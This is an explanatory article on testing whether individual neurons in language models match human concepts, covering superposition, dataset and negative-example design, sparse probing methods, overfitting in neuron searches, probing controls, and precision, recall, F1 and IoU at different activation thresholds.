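# Do neurons in language models match human concepts? Testing the match with precision and recall

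## What it means to name a neuron after a concept

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal workings of neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers in this field often name a neuron in a language model (a network that predicts text) after the human concept that seems to make it fire, such as "athlete", "French" or "sentiment". Such a name is a strong claim, because a neuron that detects athletes in the full sense fires on every athlete in the text and on nothing else. A neuron can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. It might fire on only a few athletes, or it might fire on all of them but also on coaches, stadiums and league tables.

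In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for neurons that matched more than a hundred human categories. They warned against assuming that a model divides up its input the way people would. Acting on that warning takes some care over what a neuron is and what would count as a match.

### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, while rarer strings are split into several. In the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, "Harvard" is one token when a space precedes it and two ("Har" and "vard") when none does. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at "Jordan"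 can reflect whether the sentence is about basketball or the Middle East. Neurons are in the other kind of layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately.

In the standard design, an MLP layer takes the token's vector $h$ and computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{in} h + b_{in}), \qquad \text{output} = W_{out}\, a + b_{out},$$

and the output goes back into the stream. Each entry of $a$ belongs to one neuron. For neuron $i$ the calculation is $a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$. The dot product is large when the token's vector points the same way as the neuron's own weight vector $w_i$, and the nonlinearity $\sigma$ then flattens low values. The simplest nonlinearity, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero; the models in Gurnee and colleagues' study use a smoothed relative of it, GELU.

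A neuron is one unit of an MLP layer. Its activation is a single number per token, taken immediately after the nonlinearity. The neuron fires on a token when its activation exceeds a stated threshold. Without the threshold, "fires on athletes" has no definite meaning. For example, a neuron that reaches 4.0 on "quarterback" and 0.3 on "stadium" looks selective if the threshold is 1.0, but not if it is 0.1, because it then fires on both words.

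### Features and concepts

A concept is a human category used as a label, such as athlete, French or passive verb. To measure how well a neuron matches a concept, researchers have to define the set of tokens or texts to which the label applies. Someone must decide, for example, whether a retired sprinter or a chess champion is an athlete, and whether "she" counts when it refers to a tennis player.

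A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, whether or not people have a word for it. The literature uses "concept" and "feature" inconsistently. Gurnee and colleagues reserve "feature" for properties that most humans would recognise. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "concept" for any reusable unit of information, even one with no natural human description, and "feature" for the model's representation of a human-interpretable concept. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered restricting features to what humans understand but decided against it, because a protein-folding model might pick up some chemical structure that chemists have not yet named. That choice seems right here, since a definition that admitted only familiar properties would assume that the model's features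 match human concepts.

A second ambiguity in the word "feature" causes more trouble in practice. The word can mean either something inside the network or the thing in the text that it stands for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the first the vehicle and the second the content, using terms from philosophy. A neuron is a vehicle, and its name is a hypothesis about its content. That hypothesis can be wrong even when the neuron is real and useful to the network.

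Familiar names make it easy to forget that a neuron may match a human concept only partly. OpenAI's 2017 "sentiment neuron" correlated reasonably well with human sentiment labels on a standard set of sentences, but that correlation supports a much weaker claim than the word "sentiment" suggests. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose writing the label as sentiment with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that the overlap is partial and that researchers tend to see human-like things in networks. They assume that machine and human concepts differ, so their paper is not evidence that the sentiment neuron departs from human sentiment in any particular way.

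### Why neurons and concepts may come apart

Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its next-token predictions, so the model learns distinctions that help it predict. As Gurnee and colleagues note, nothing in this procedure favours representations that humans can read. Knowing that someone is an athlete helps predict the next word mostly because it makes certain words (scores, seasons, clubs) more likely, and many of the same words are likely after the name of a team or a stadium. One broad category covering athletes, teams and stadiums might well be more useful to the model than the narrower one that English calls "athlete".

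Text also has far more properties worth tracking than a layer has neurons. A layer with $d$ neurons produces $d$-dimensional vectors, which have room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. Gurnee and colleagues point out that GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and has probably picked up information about more people than that, even without counting places, phrases or programming languages.

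According to the superposition hypothesis, a model can represent more features than it has dimensions. This is possible because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, usually spread over several neurons, and each neuron takes part in several features. Because the directions aren't exactly at right angles, the features interfere with each other, and the presence of one looks like a faint trace of others.

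Rare features can share neurons with little interference because they seldom occur together. If two unrelated features each occur on one token in a thousand, both occur on about one token in a million. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a tiny network that had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

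Naming a neuron after one concept often leaves out part of what it responds to, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features rather than just one, as a monosemantic neuron does. Gurnee and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to one feature of Python code and another of romance novels. Since the two kinds of text rarely appear together, the rest of the network can use context to distinguish them. They also found real cases, including a neuron in their smallest model that fires on "factors" in "prime factors" and on a huge variety of unrelated phrases, such as a fragment of German words that begin with "Schönhe".

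It is still unclear whether superposition causes polysemanticity in large models. Barez and colleagues stress that this is a hypothesis, and they cite work by Lecomte and others (2024) in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every feature. Polysemanticity can be observed in a single neuron, whereas proving superposition would require counting features across a whole layer. For checking whether a neuron's name fits, polysemanticity is what matters, whatever its cause.

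### Why some neurons may still match

Despite all this, the nonlinearity gives us a reason to look for concepts in single neurons.

Someone could rotate all the vectors in the residual stream, adjust the weights that read from and write to it, and have essentially the same model with completely different coordinates, so there is no special reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something. This doesn't work inside the MLP, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, a ReLU turns two neurons with values (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, to (√2, 0), the ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the result depends on the axes, researchers say that MLP neurons form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture distinguishes their directions from all others. A feature with its own neuron also has its own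 threshold and can vary without affecting neighbouring features, which creates some pressure during training to align features with neurons.

Elhage and colleagues describe this only as an incentive, and superposition works against it. The tendency to align with individual neurons is still measurable. Gurnee and colleagues found that the best individual neurons recognised compound words such as "social security" better than the best random mixtures of neurons did.

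More recent work supports the same conclusion. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that could account for its choice between verb forms like "is" and "are". About 200 neurons were nearly enough. That is as compact as a description built from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express activations in units that are easier to interpret. This result is good evidence that neurons are meaningful parts of the computation, but weaker evidence that each one has a simple name in English.

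Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how distinguishable the texts that activate a unit are. They compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B with features from transcoders, which are learned sparse approximations of an MLP layer. On each unit's strongest activations, the neurons scored about as well as the features. On examples from across the whole range of activation, the neurons' scores dropped noticeably more than the features'. A name can therefore be right about a neuron's strongest activations and wrong about most of the times it is active, which is another reason to state the activation threshold.

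### Three ways for a name to miss

An ontology divides things into categories, setting where each category's boundaries lie and how general it is. A human-convenient ontology uses categories that people already have words for and find natural. A neuron can fail to fit a concept from such an ontology in quite different ways.

The neuron may respond to a broader or narrower category than the concept it is named after. Similarly, a small child may call every four-legged animal "dog" or use the word only for the family spaniel. Both are ordinary categories, but the first is broader than the adult one and the second is narrower.

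A neuron may respond to a category that is about as general as the human concept but has a different boundary. For example, botanists count tomatoes and cucumbers as fruits but not rhubarb, while cooks often do the reverse. Both categories include apples and pears, but neither contains the other.

A neuron may also respond to several unrelated things. Someone who looks at only a few of the inputs that activate it might see the same one of those things each time and name the neuron after it.

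| | Tokens on which the neuron fires | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Different generality | contain the concept, or form a part of it | "dog" for all four-legged animals |
| Different boundary | overlap with the concept, with members missing on both sides | the cook's fruit and the botanist's |
| Unrelated mixture | include some or all of the concept, plus things with no connection to it | the kitchen drawer |

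A neuron that matches a broader category and one that matches a mixture of concepts can have identical counts, since both fire on the concept and on much else. They differ in whether the things they fire on belong together. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron faceted if it responds to different things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, and polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, such as dice and poetry. They concede that "shared meaning" is a subjective standard, and nobody has a formal one to replace it. Because people judge which things are related, a neuron that seems polysemantic could be tracking some regularity that nobody has noticed.

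*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that effectively resist translation into human terms. Most mismatches between a neuron and its label need not involve such concepts. For example, a neuron for sport in general would fit the label "athlete" badly but the label "sport" well, so it would only need a better label.

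### Where the warning comes from

Gurnee and colleagues discuss neurons that only partly matched grammatical categories such as the passive verb, and warn against assuming "an ontology convenient or familiar to humans". They illustrate the warning with two neurons, which would be weak evidence for a general theory of how models categorise, but a few clear mismatches are enough to show that naming a neuron after a concept requires a test.

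The search behind it was much wider. It covered seven models from Pythia, a suite that the research group EleutherAI built for this sort of study, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and between 12,288 and 524,288 neurons. The team assembled over 100 yes-or-no categories in ten collections:

- the natural language of a text, the programming language of a source file, and the kind of archive a document came from
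- parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, and word forms such as tense
- surface properties such as capital letters, compound words, and the parts of a LaTeX document
- facts about people, including occupation and, for athletes, their sport

For each category, they trained simple classifiers that could use only a few neurons, sometimes only one, and then examined the most promising neurons individually. This is how they found the athlete neurons, which turned out to respond to sport more broadly.

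The Pythia models are small and old by 2026 standards. Even in 2023, the largest was, by the team's account, less than a tenth the size of frontier models. All seven share one design and were trained on the same text, and the study covered only properties that are either present or absent. Gurnee and colleagues expected their basic insights to carry over to models like GPT-4, but they had no way to check.

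Later work has extended the question to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, including Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters. Neurons in these models differ somewhat from those in older designs, because their activation is the product of two terms and can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that positive and negative activations correspond to nearly perpendicular directions in the input, and they treat each such neuron as two separate units. A name for such a neuron is incomplete unless it specifies the sign.

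## Choosing the examples and finding the candidate neuron

To test whether a neuron matches a concept such as "athlete", researchers start with a set of labelled examples. Examples that belong to the concept are called positives, and all the others are called negatives. Researchers then search the model for the neuron whose activation best separates the two groups. The search always returns a best neuron, even when the examples are badly chosen or no neuron fits the concept, so researchers put most of their care into choosing the examples and checking the neuron they find.

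### What the negatives decide

Positive examples are usually easy to choose. For the concept "politician", they are the names of politicians in ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues use this concept to show how much the test depends on the negative examples.

If the negatives are the names of people who aren't politicians, a neuron that fires on everything political, including phrases like "The Democratic Party", will look like a perfect politician neuron. This is because the dataset has no political text besides the politicians' names. With random tokens as negatives, a neuron that fires on every person's name will look almost perfect, because very few random tokens name a person. So will the political neuron, because few random tokens are about politics either.

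| What the neuron fires on | Negatives: other people's names | Negatives: random tokens | Negatives: other people's names plus political text that names no politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | passes | passes | passes |
| Anything political | passes | nearly passes | fails |
| Any person | fails | nearly passes | fails |

The last design works because it includes negatives on which each rival neuron would fire. But nobody can list every rival in advance, and Gurnee and colleagues describe the general tension but don't give a procedure for resolving it. Their politician data has the same weakness as the first design. It contrasts politicians with actors, athletes, journalists, researchers and singers, so a neuron that does well on it could be tracking either politicians or politics.

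For some other categories, the researchers chose negatives much closer to the concept. When they looked for neurons that track verb tense, every negative was also a verb. For the numerators of fractions, half the negatives were denominators and half were random tokens, to guard against both near misses and gross errors. For each compound word, such as "social security", they used 2,000 passages that ended in the phrase and 8,000 that ended in a phrase sharing only one of its words. Many neurons separated these almost perfectly but also fired on a great many unrelated phrases, which the test missed because matched negatives rule out only the alternatives that researchers think to include.

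*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) gives an idea of how large the effect can be. It studies classifiers that detect malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads. In the standard training data, the attacks differed from the negatives in formatting and in their position in the conversation, so a classifier could succeed by learning those differences. The paper added matched negatives, including a "clean twin" for many of the attacks, which had the same document in the same position but without the malicious instruction. With the same classifier, false alarms on clean twins fell from 59% to 17%.

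Other classifiers still have this problem. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), classifiers for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that classifiers meant to measure language learners' proficiency tended to detect the language and topic of the texts instead. Their performance dropped by 37.9% on texts from a different source. These classifiers could use more than one neuron, but a search for single neurons depends on its examples in the same way.

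### Building the athlete dataset

For the athlete data, Gurnee and colleagues took people's names and sports from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and searched for the names in the Pile, the text collection behind the Pythia models. This gave them 5,000 sequences covering American football, association football, baseball, basketball and ice hockey. Each sport accounts for 20% of the sequences, so when the target is basketball, about 1,000 are positive and the other 4,000 are negative.

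Several choices in the design remove particular confounds:

- All the negatives are athletes too, so a neuron that fires on every person, or on every athlete, gains nothing.
- Each sequence is 128 tokens long and ends with the name, with padding at the front where the source has too little text. The name is always in the same place, so a neuron that tracks position gains nothing either.
- The classifier reads only the surname tokens. First names correlate with traits such as gender, and reading the surname reduces that influence.
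- No name appears more than three times, so there are over 300 different players behind each sport. A neuron that recognises one very famous player can't win on that alone.

Skipping the first name weakens its influence but doesn't remove it, because attention can carry information from the first name to the surname. The text before the name is a bigger confound. It may well mention the NBA or a quarterback, in which case a neuron that responds to the topic of the passage will do as well as one that responds to the player. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) avoids this by using only the name as the text. Its basketball task has "Jimmy Butler" as a positive and "Steve Balboni" as a negative, so the model has to recall the sport from the name alone.

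The labels can also be wrong, because when several people share a name, Gurnee and colleagues assume the text refers to the one with the most information on Wikidata. A passage about the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan would probably get the label "basketball".

Like the politician data, the athlete data contains only names, so it can't tell us whether a neuron responds to "basketball player" or to "basketball". The neurons' behaviour on ordinary text later showed that this gap mattered.

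### Averaging over a passage

Some concepts, such as being written in French, apply to a whole passage and not to any one word. A neuron for French might fire on every French token or only on some of them, so nobody knows in advance which tokens' activations to use. Researchers usually average each neuron's activation over the passage and treat the average as a single example. Gurnee and colleagues did this with about 28,000 passages from the European Parliament's proceedings in nine languages.

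Averaging hides where in the passage the neuron fired. If a quarter of the tokens in a French passage are nouns, a neuron with an activation of 1 on every token has the same average as a neuron with an activation of 4 on the nouns and 0 on everything else. The averaged data therefore can't distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns. Taking the maximum would separate these two, but it would confuse a neuron that fires throughout the passage with one that fires equally strongly on a single word. The remedy is to use averages only to find the candidate neuron and then check its activation on each token, as Gurnee and colleagues did for their French neuron.

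Whole passages also introduce confounds. The opening lines of a parliamentary speech often reveal the speaker's country, so the team took a random stretch from each document. In source code, they skipped the first 50 tokens, which are often a licence notice in plain English. They still thought their language classifiers could be picking up some style or topic.

### Searching with k-sparse probes

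A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a human label. An ordinary linear probe can put some weight on every neuron in a layer, so it can succeed without showing which neurons matter. A k-sparse probe may use at most $k$ of them. It labels a token as positive when

$$b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j a_j > 0, \qquad |S| \le k,$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $S$ is the chosen set of neurons, and the weights $w_j$ and the offset $b$ come from training. With $k = 1$ the probe is just a threshold on one neuron, which makes it a direct test of the neuron's name.

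Choosing $S$ is the hard part. Each layer of Pythia 6.9B, the largest model Gurnee and colleagues studied, has 16,384 neurons. Trying them one at a time is easy, but there are 134 million pairs and about $10^{29}$ sets of eight, so researchers usually score each neuron and keep the top $k$.

The simplest score is the mean difference, which is a neuron's average activation on the positives minus its average on the negatives:

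$$s_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} a_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} a_{ij}.$$

Here $P$ and $N$ are the sets of positives and negatives, and $a_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on example $i$. Because the score uses the absolute value, it also finds neurons whose activation drops when the concept is present. The score doesn't account for how much each neuron's activation varies within the two groups. A neuron that averages 10 on athletes and 7 elsewhere scores 3, even if its activations vary so much that the groups overlap. A neuron that is always 1 on athletes and 0 elsewhere scores only 1, though it is the better detector. The F-statistic corrects for this by comparing the difference between the groups with the variation inside them.

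Mutual information measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Unlike the mean difference, it can detect a neuron whose activation is moderate when the concept is present and either higher or lower when it is absent. But a single threshold can't use that pattern, so this advantage helps little when $k = 1$.

L1 ranking trains a probe on all the neurons together, with a penalty on the total size of the weights that pushes most weights to zero. It then ranks the neurons by the weights that remain. If two neurons carry the same information, the probe may keep only one, so a low rank doesn't show that a neuron is unrelated to the concept.

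Adaptive thresholding repeats this kind of training in stages, each time retraining the probe on only the neurons with the largest weights, until few are left. Gurnee and colleagues used it to go from 256 neurons down to 1, which shows how performance declines as the probe uses fewer neurons.

Optimal sparse probing treats the choice of neurons as an exact optimisation problem. The algorithm narrows the range in which a better answer could lie until it proves that none exists. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues gave it only the 50 neurons with the highest mean difference, so it could not select any neuron ranked lower. They also stopped it after a minute, and for larger $k$ it often ran out of time before completing the proof.

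### How the methods compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared most of these methods, but not adaptive thresholding, across all their models and categories. They measured performance with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall, on examples that were not used to train the probes.

| Method | F1 at k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
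| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 ranking | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The mean difference takes the least compute and is as good as any other method for finding a single neuron. Optimal sparse probing takes about 180 times as long and does no better at $k = 1$. The methods that consider neurons together perform slightly better at $k = 8$, where it matters whether the chosen neurons complement one another.

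Gurnee and colleagues recommend the mean difference for speed, adaptive thresholding for sweeping over many values of $k$, and optimal sparse probing for a formal guarantee. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of models that process tables of data, fits a separate classifier to each neuron and keeps the best. When $k = 1$, this is equivalent to optimal sparse probing, so it gives the same guarantee with less computation. A sensible procedure is to use the mean difference to find promising layers and then fit a classifier to each neuron in those layers.

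Random neurons score surprisingly high. If 20% of the examples are positive, calling everything positive gives an F1 of only 0.33, but a single random neuron averages 0.573 and eight of them reach 0.755. Information about a concept is spread widely through a layer, so a decent score doesn't show that a neuron is special. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which looks for neurons that predict factual errors, makes a stricter comparison. It compares each selected set with 250 random sets that have the same number of neurons from each layer. Selection helps most when the sets are very small, and a few hundred random neurons recover much of the signal.

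Methods with similar scores can also pick different neurons. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) searches for units that distinguish machine-written text from human text, and compares L1 ranking with scoring each unit on its own. The two methods chose largely different units, and for four of the text generators, L1 ranking did at least as well with 4 to 13 times fewer units. So the neuron a search finds for a concept may not be the only good one.

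Some concepts have no good candidate neuron. Gurnee and colleagues expected to find one for false statements, but small probes did poorly, and performance kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons. They suspected that even this larger probe was detecting unexpected words rather than falsehood.

When one neuron does poorly and a few do well, the cause may be superposition, or the concept may be a combination of simpler ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female soccer players. A model could represent them with three neurons, one each for living people, women and soccer, that each match their own concept well. A 1-sparse probe for the combination would then fail and a 3-sparse probe would succeed, even without superposition.

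### Why the winner needs fresh data

Picking the best of many neurons favours those that happened to do well on the examples used. Suppose someone searches all 524,288 neurons in Pythia 6.9B using 10 athletes and 10 non-athletes. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 items from 20, so a neuron with no connection to athletes has a 1 in 184,756 chance of ranking all the athletes above all the non-athletes. The search should therefore find nearly three neurons that separate the examples perfectly by luck. These neurons would probably do no better than chance on 20 new examples.

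Adding more examples, even if they are all negatives, quickly shrinks this risk. With 10 athletes and 1,000 non-athletes, perfect separation by luck is practically impossible. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) similarly found that very few positives can be enough to detect spam when negatives are plentiful. But extra negatives don't make the positives more representative. If all 10 athletes are quarterbacks, the search may return a neuron that detects quarterbacks rather than athletes in general.

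Researchers therefore need three separate sets of examples. They fit the probes on the first, use the second to choose between neurons, layers and methods, and test the final choice once on the third. Kantamneni and colleagues follow this rule and explain that someone who tries many options and reports the one with the best test score may mistake luck for a real advantage. For names, all the passages about one person should go into the same set. Otherwise a neuron that recognises a few individuals will do well on new examples about the same people.

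Published work often follows this rule only partly. Gurnee and colleagues measured F1 on unseen examples but used those same examples to choose which layer to report. In 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski applied a similar procedure to Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with 113 tasks and up to 32 neurons per probe. They tuned each probe on validation data but also chose the best layer by its test score. This inflates the scores in the table above, though probably not by much, because there are only a few dozen layers to choose from.

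Testing on fresh data guards against chance matches, but not against patterns that would appear in any network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard analysis found that a dead salmon's brain "responded" to photographs of people. The paper runs a similar test on a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Across 300 film reviews, some directions in the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. Correcting for the number of tests removes most findings of this kind. But a probe on the same random network also did better than chance on reviews it had not seen, because even random weights preserve information about which words are present. The paper recommends repeating the whole analysis on a copy of the model with random weights and measuring how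 much better the trained model does.

### Objections to probing

A probe is itself a small learning system, so its success may reflect what it has learned rather than what the model represents. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict these labels. A probe can solve this control task only by memorising each word's label. The paper defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

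In ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task. A more complex probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the control task. The two probes were almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the more complex one could have got most of its score by memorising words.

Limiting the probe to one neuron largely answers this objection, because a probe with one weight and one threshold can't store a list of words. The search itself adds some capacity. Choosing one of 524,288 ($2^{19}$) neurons is enough to fit about 19 random yes-or-no labels, which is negligible with thousands of examples.

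Sparsity doesn't help when the examples contain a shortcut, and random labels for words may not reveal it either. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the original control tasks because each word always has the same label, while in real English "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe ranked worst on selectivity but best on other tests.

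A better approach is to design the control to test a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls to test whether its probes detect only how far a model has got in its written reasoning. One gives every state at the same position the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only from position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, which is good evidence that they detected more than position. For the athlete data, a similar control could shuffle the sports among players whose names appear in similar passages, to see how much of a neuron's score comes from the surrounding text.

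In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) raised two further problems. They studied the 768 coordinates of multilingual BERT's word vectors rather than MLP neurons, but their arguments apply to both.

The first problem is that a probe's score mixes up how well a method ranked the neurons with how well the classifier used them. In a test of three rankings with two classifiers across 156 settings, one classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking in about half of the settings. At $k = 1$ this problem mostly disappears, because researchers can fit the same simple classifier to every neuron and compare the results directly. For larger $k$, Gurnee and colleagues rely on optimal sparse probing, but its guarantee of optimality covers only the 50 neurons that passed the first filter.

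The second problem is that a model may encode information it doesn't use. Antverg and Belinkov tested this by changing activations and seeing how the model's predictions changed. When they shifted 50 coordinates of Spanish words towards the average for the other grammatical gender, 37% of predictions became the right word in the wrong gender. They had chosen those coordinates by mean difference. This simple score usually did worse than the other two rankings in the probing tests but generally did better when activations were changed, which is another point in its favour. Setting the same 50 coordinates to zero had almost no effect, so the result also depends on how the activations are changed.

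Sparsity doesn't solve this second problem. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a probe with so little capacity gives a more reliable sign that the model uses the information, but their own results for facts about people give reason to doubt this. Ablating individual neurons that tracked people's gender, their occupation or whether they were alive had very little effect on how well the model classified people on those properties. They suggest that the model may have worked out the fact in an earlier layer, or that other neurons could do the same job. Barez and colleagues treat locating information in a model as a starting point and recommend interventions to test whether it affects behaviour. A high score on a 1-sparse probe is evidence about what makes a neuron fire. Precision and recall can test this, but they don't show what the rest of the model does with the signal.

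## Computing precision and recall without being misled

Precision and recall compare the set $F$ of tokens on which the neuron fires with the set $C$ of tokens to which the concept applies. Every token in the test data falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is in $F$ and whether it is in $C$.

| | Concept applies | Concept doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| **Neuron fires** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
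| **Neuron doesn't fire** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that belong to the concept, and recall is the share of the concept on which the neuron fires:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|C|}.$$

Precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of tokens that express the concept and also make the neuron fire. Suppose 10,000 tokens include 200 that name an athlete, and a neuron fires on 400 tokens, 180 of which name an athlete. Its precision is 180/400 = 0.45 and its recall is 180/200 = 0.90. The neuron fires on 90% of the athlete tokens, but more than half of the tokens it fires on don't name an athlete.

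Precision and recall depend on what counts as one example. If a surname is split into four tokens and the neuron fires only on the last, counting by token gives a recall of 0.25, while counting by name gives 1. Researchers often avoid this problem by taking the neuron's highest activation over the whole name or passage. But a longer stretch of text gives the neuron more chances to fire by accident. A neuron that fires on 2% of irrelevant tokens would fire at least once in about 38% of irrelevant 24-token passages, if its firings were independent.

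### Combining the two numbers

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{2\,|F \cap C|}{|F| + |C|}.$$

*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) points out that the last form of F1 is the overlap divided by the average size of the two sets. For the athlete neuron, this is 360/600 = 0.60. The ordinary average of 0.45 and 0.90 is 0.675. F1 is lower because it is a harmonic mean, which stays closer to the smaller number and is zero if either number is zero.

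Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, divides the overlap by everything in either set:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|F \cup C|} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}.$$

Here it is 180/420, or about 0.43. IoU contains no information that F1 lacks. Subtracting F1 from 2 gives

$$2 - F_1 = \frac{2\,(TP + FP + FN)}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

and dividing F1 by this cancels the common denominator:

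$$\frac{F_1}{2 - F_1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,(TP + FP + FN)} = \text{IoU}.$$

Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F*, recommend this conversion because F1 is hard to interpret. F1 averages precision and recall, which are shares of two different groups, so it isn't itself the share of anything. Of all the tokens that are in the concept or make the neuron fire, IoU is the share for which both are true. The paper also converts F1 into the number of correct firings per error, $F_1 / (2 - 2F_1)$. An F1 of 0.60 means 0.75 correct firings for every error, and an F1 of 0.95 means 9.5.

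IoU always rises when F1 rises, so the two rank individual neurons in the same order, but their averages can rank groups of neurons differently. For example, a pair of neurons with F1 scores of 1.0 and 0.2 averages 0.60, slightly lower than a pair with scores of 0.62 each. Converted to IoU, the first pair averages 0.56 and the second 0.45.

Neither measure uses the true negatives, which suits neurons. Almost every token in ordinary text is outside the concept and leaves the neuron silent, so counting those tokens would make nearly any neuron look like a good match. Both measures also treat false positives and false negatives alike, which is a more serious limitation. A neuron with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.45 has the same F1 as the athlete neuron above, though it makes the opposite mistake. Readers need precision and recall separately to tell whether a neuron mostly fires outside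 the named concept or mostly stays silent within it.

### Moving the threshold

A neuron's precision and recall both depend on the threshold, so neither has a single value. The example below uses invented numbers for a test set with 1,000 tokens that name athletes and 9,000 that don't.

| Threshold | Athlete tokens that fire | Other tokens that fire | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
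| 0.1 | 980 | 2,940 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 800 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3.0 | 300 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Depending on the threshold, this neuron could look far too broad for "athlete", a good match, or far too narrow. Raising the threshold removes tokens from $F$, so recall can only fall or stay the same. Precision usually rises, but it doesn't have to, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) notes. If a neuron's strongest activations are on stadiums, raising the threshold removes the athletes first, and precision falls. A precision-recall curve, which plots the two numbers at every threshold, would show this.

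Published studies set different thresholds for when a neuron counts as firing. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, count any activation above zero, so a faint response counts as much as a strong one. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, count a neuron as firing on a fixed fraction of the inputs, such as the 5% with the highest activations.

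Counting a fixed fraction of tokens as firing limits precision and recall, however well the neuron matches the concept. If the top 5% of tokens count as firing and the concept covers 20% of tokens, recall can't exceed 0.25. If the concept covers 0.1%, precision can't exceed 0.02, because even a perfect neuron is counted as firing on 50 tokens for every one in the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues tune the fraction on a small set of neurons and acknowledge that it is hard to find one value that works for all of them.

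### What balanced class weights do

Gurnee and colleagues get the threshold from a 1-sparse probe, which turns the neuron's activation into an estimated probability that the concept applies and labels the token positive when the estimate exceeds one half. Training adjusts the probe to reduce its total penalty for bad estimates. When 80% of the examples are negatives, they normally account for most of that penalty, so training makes the probe less likely to label any token positive.

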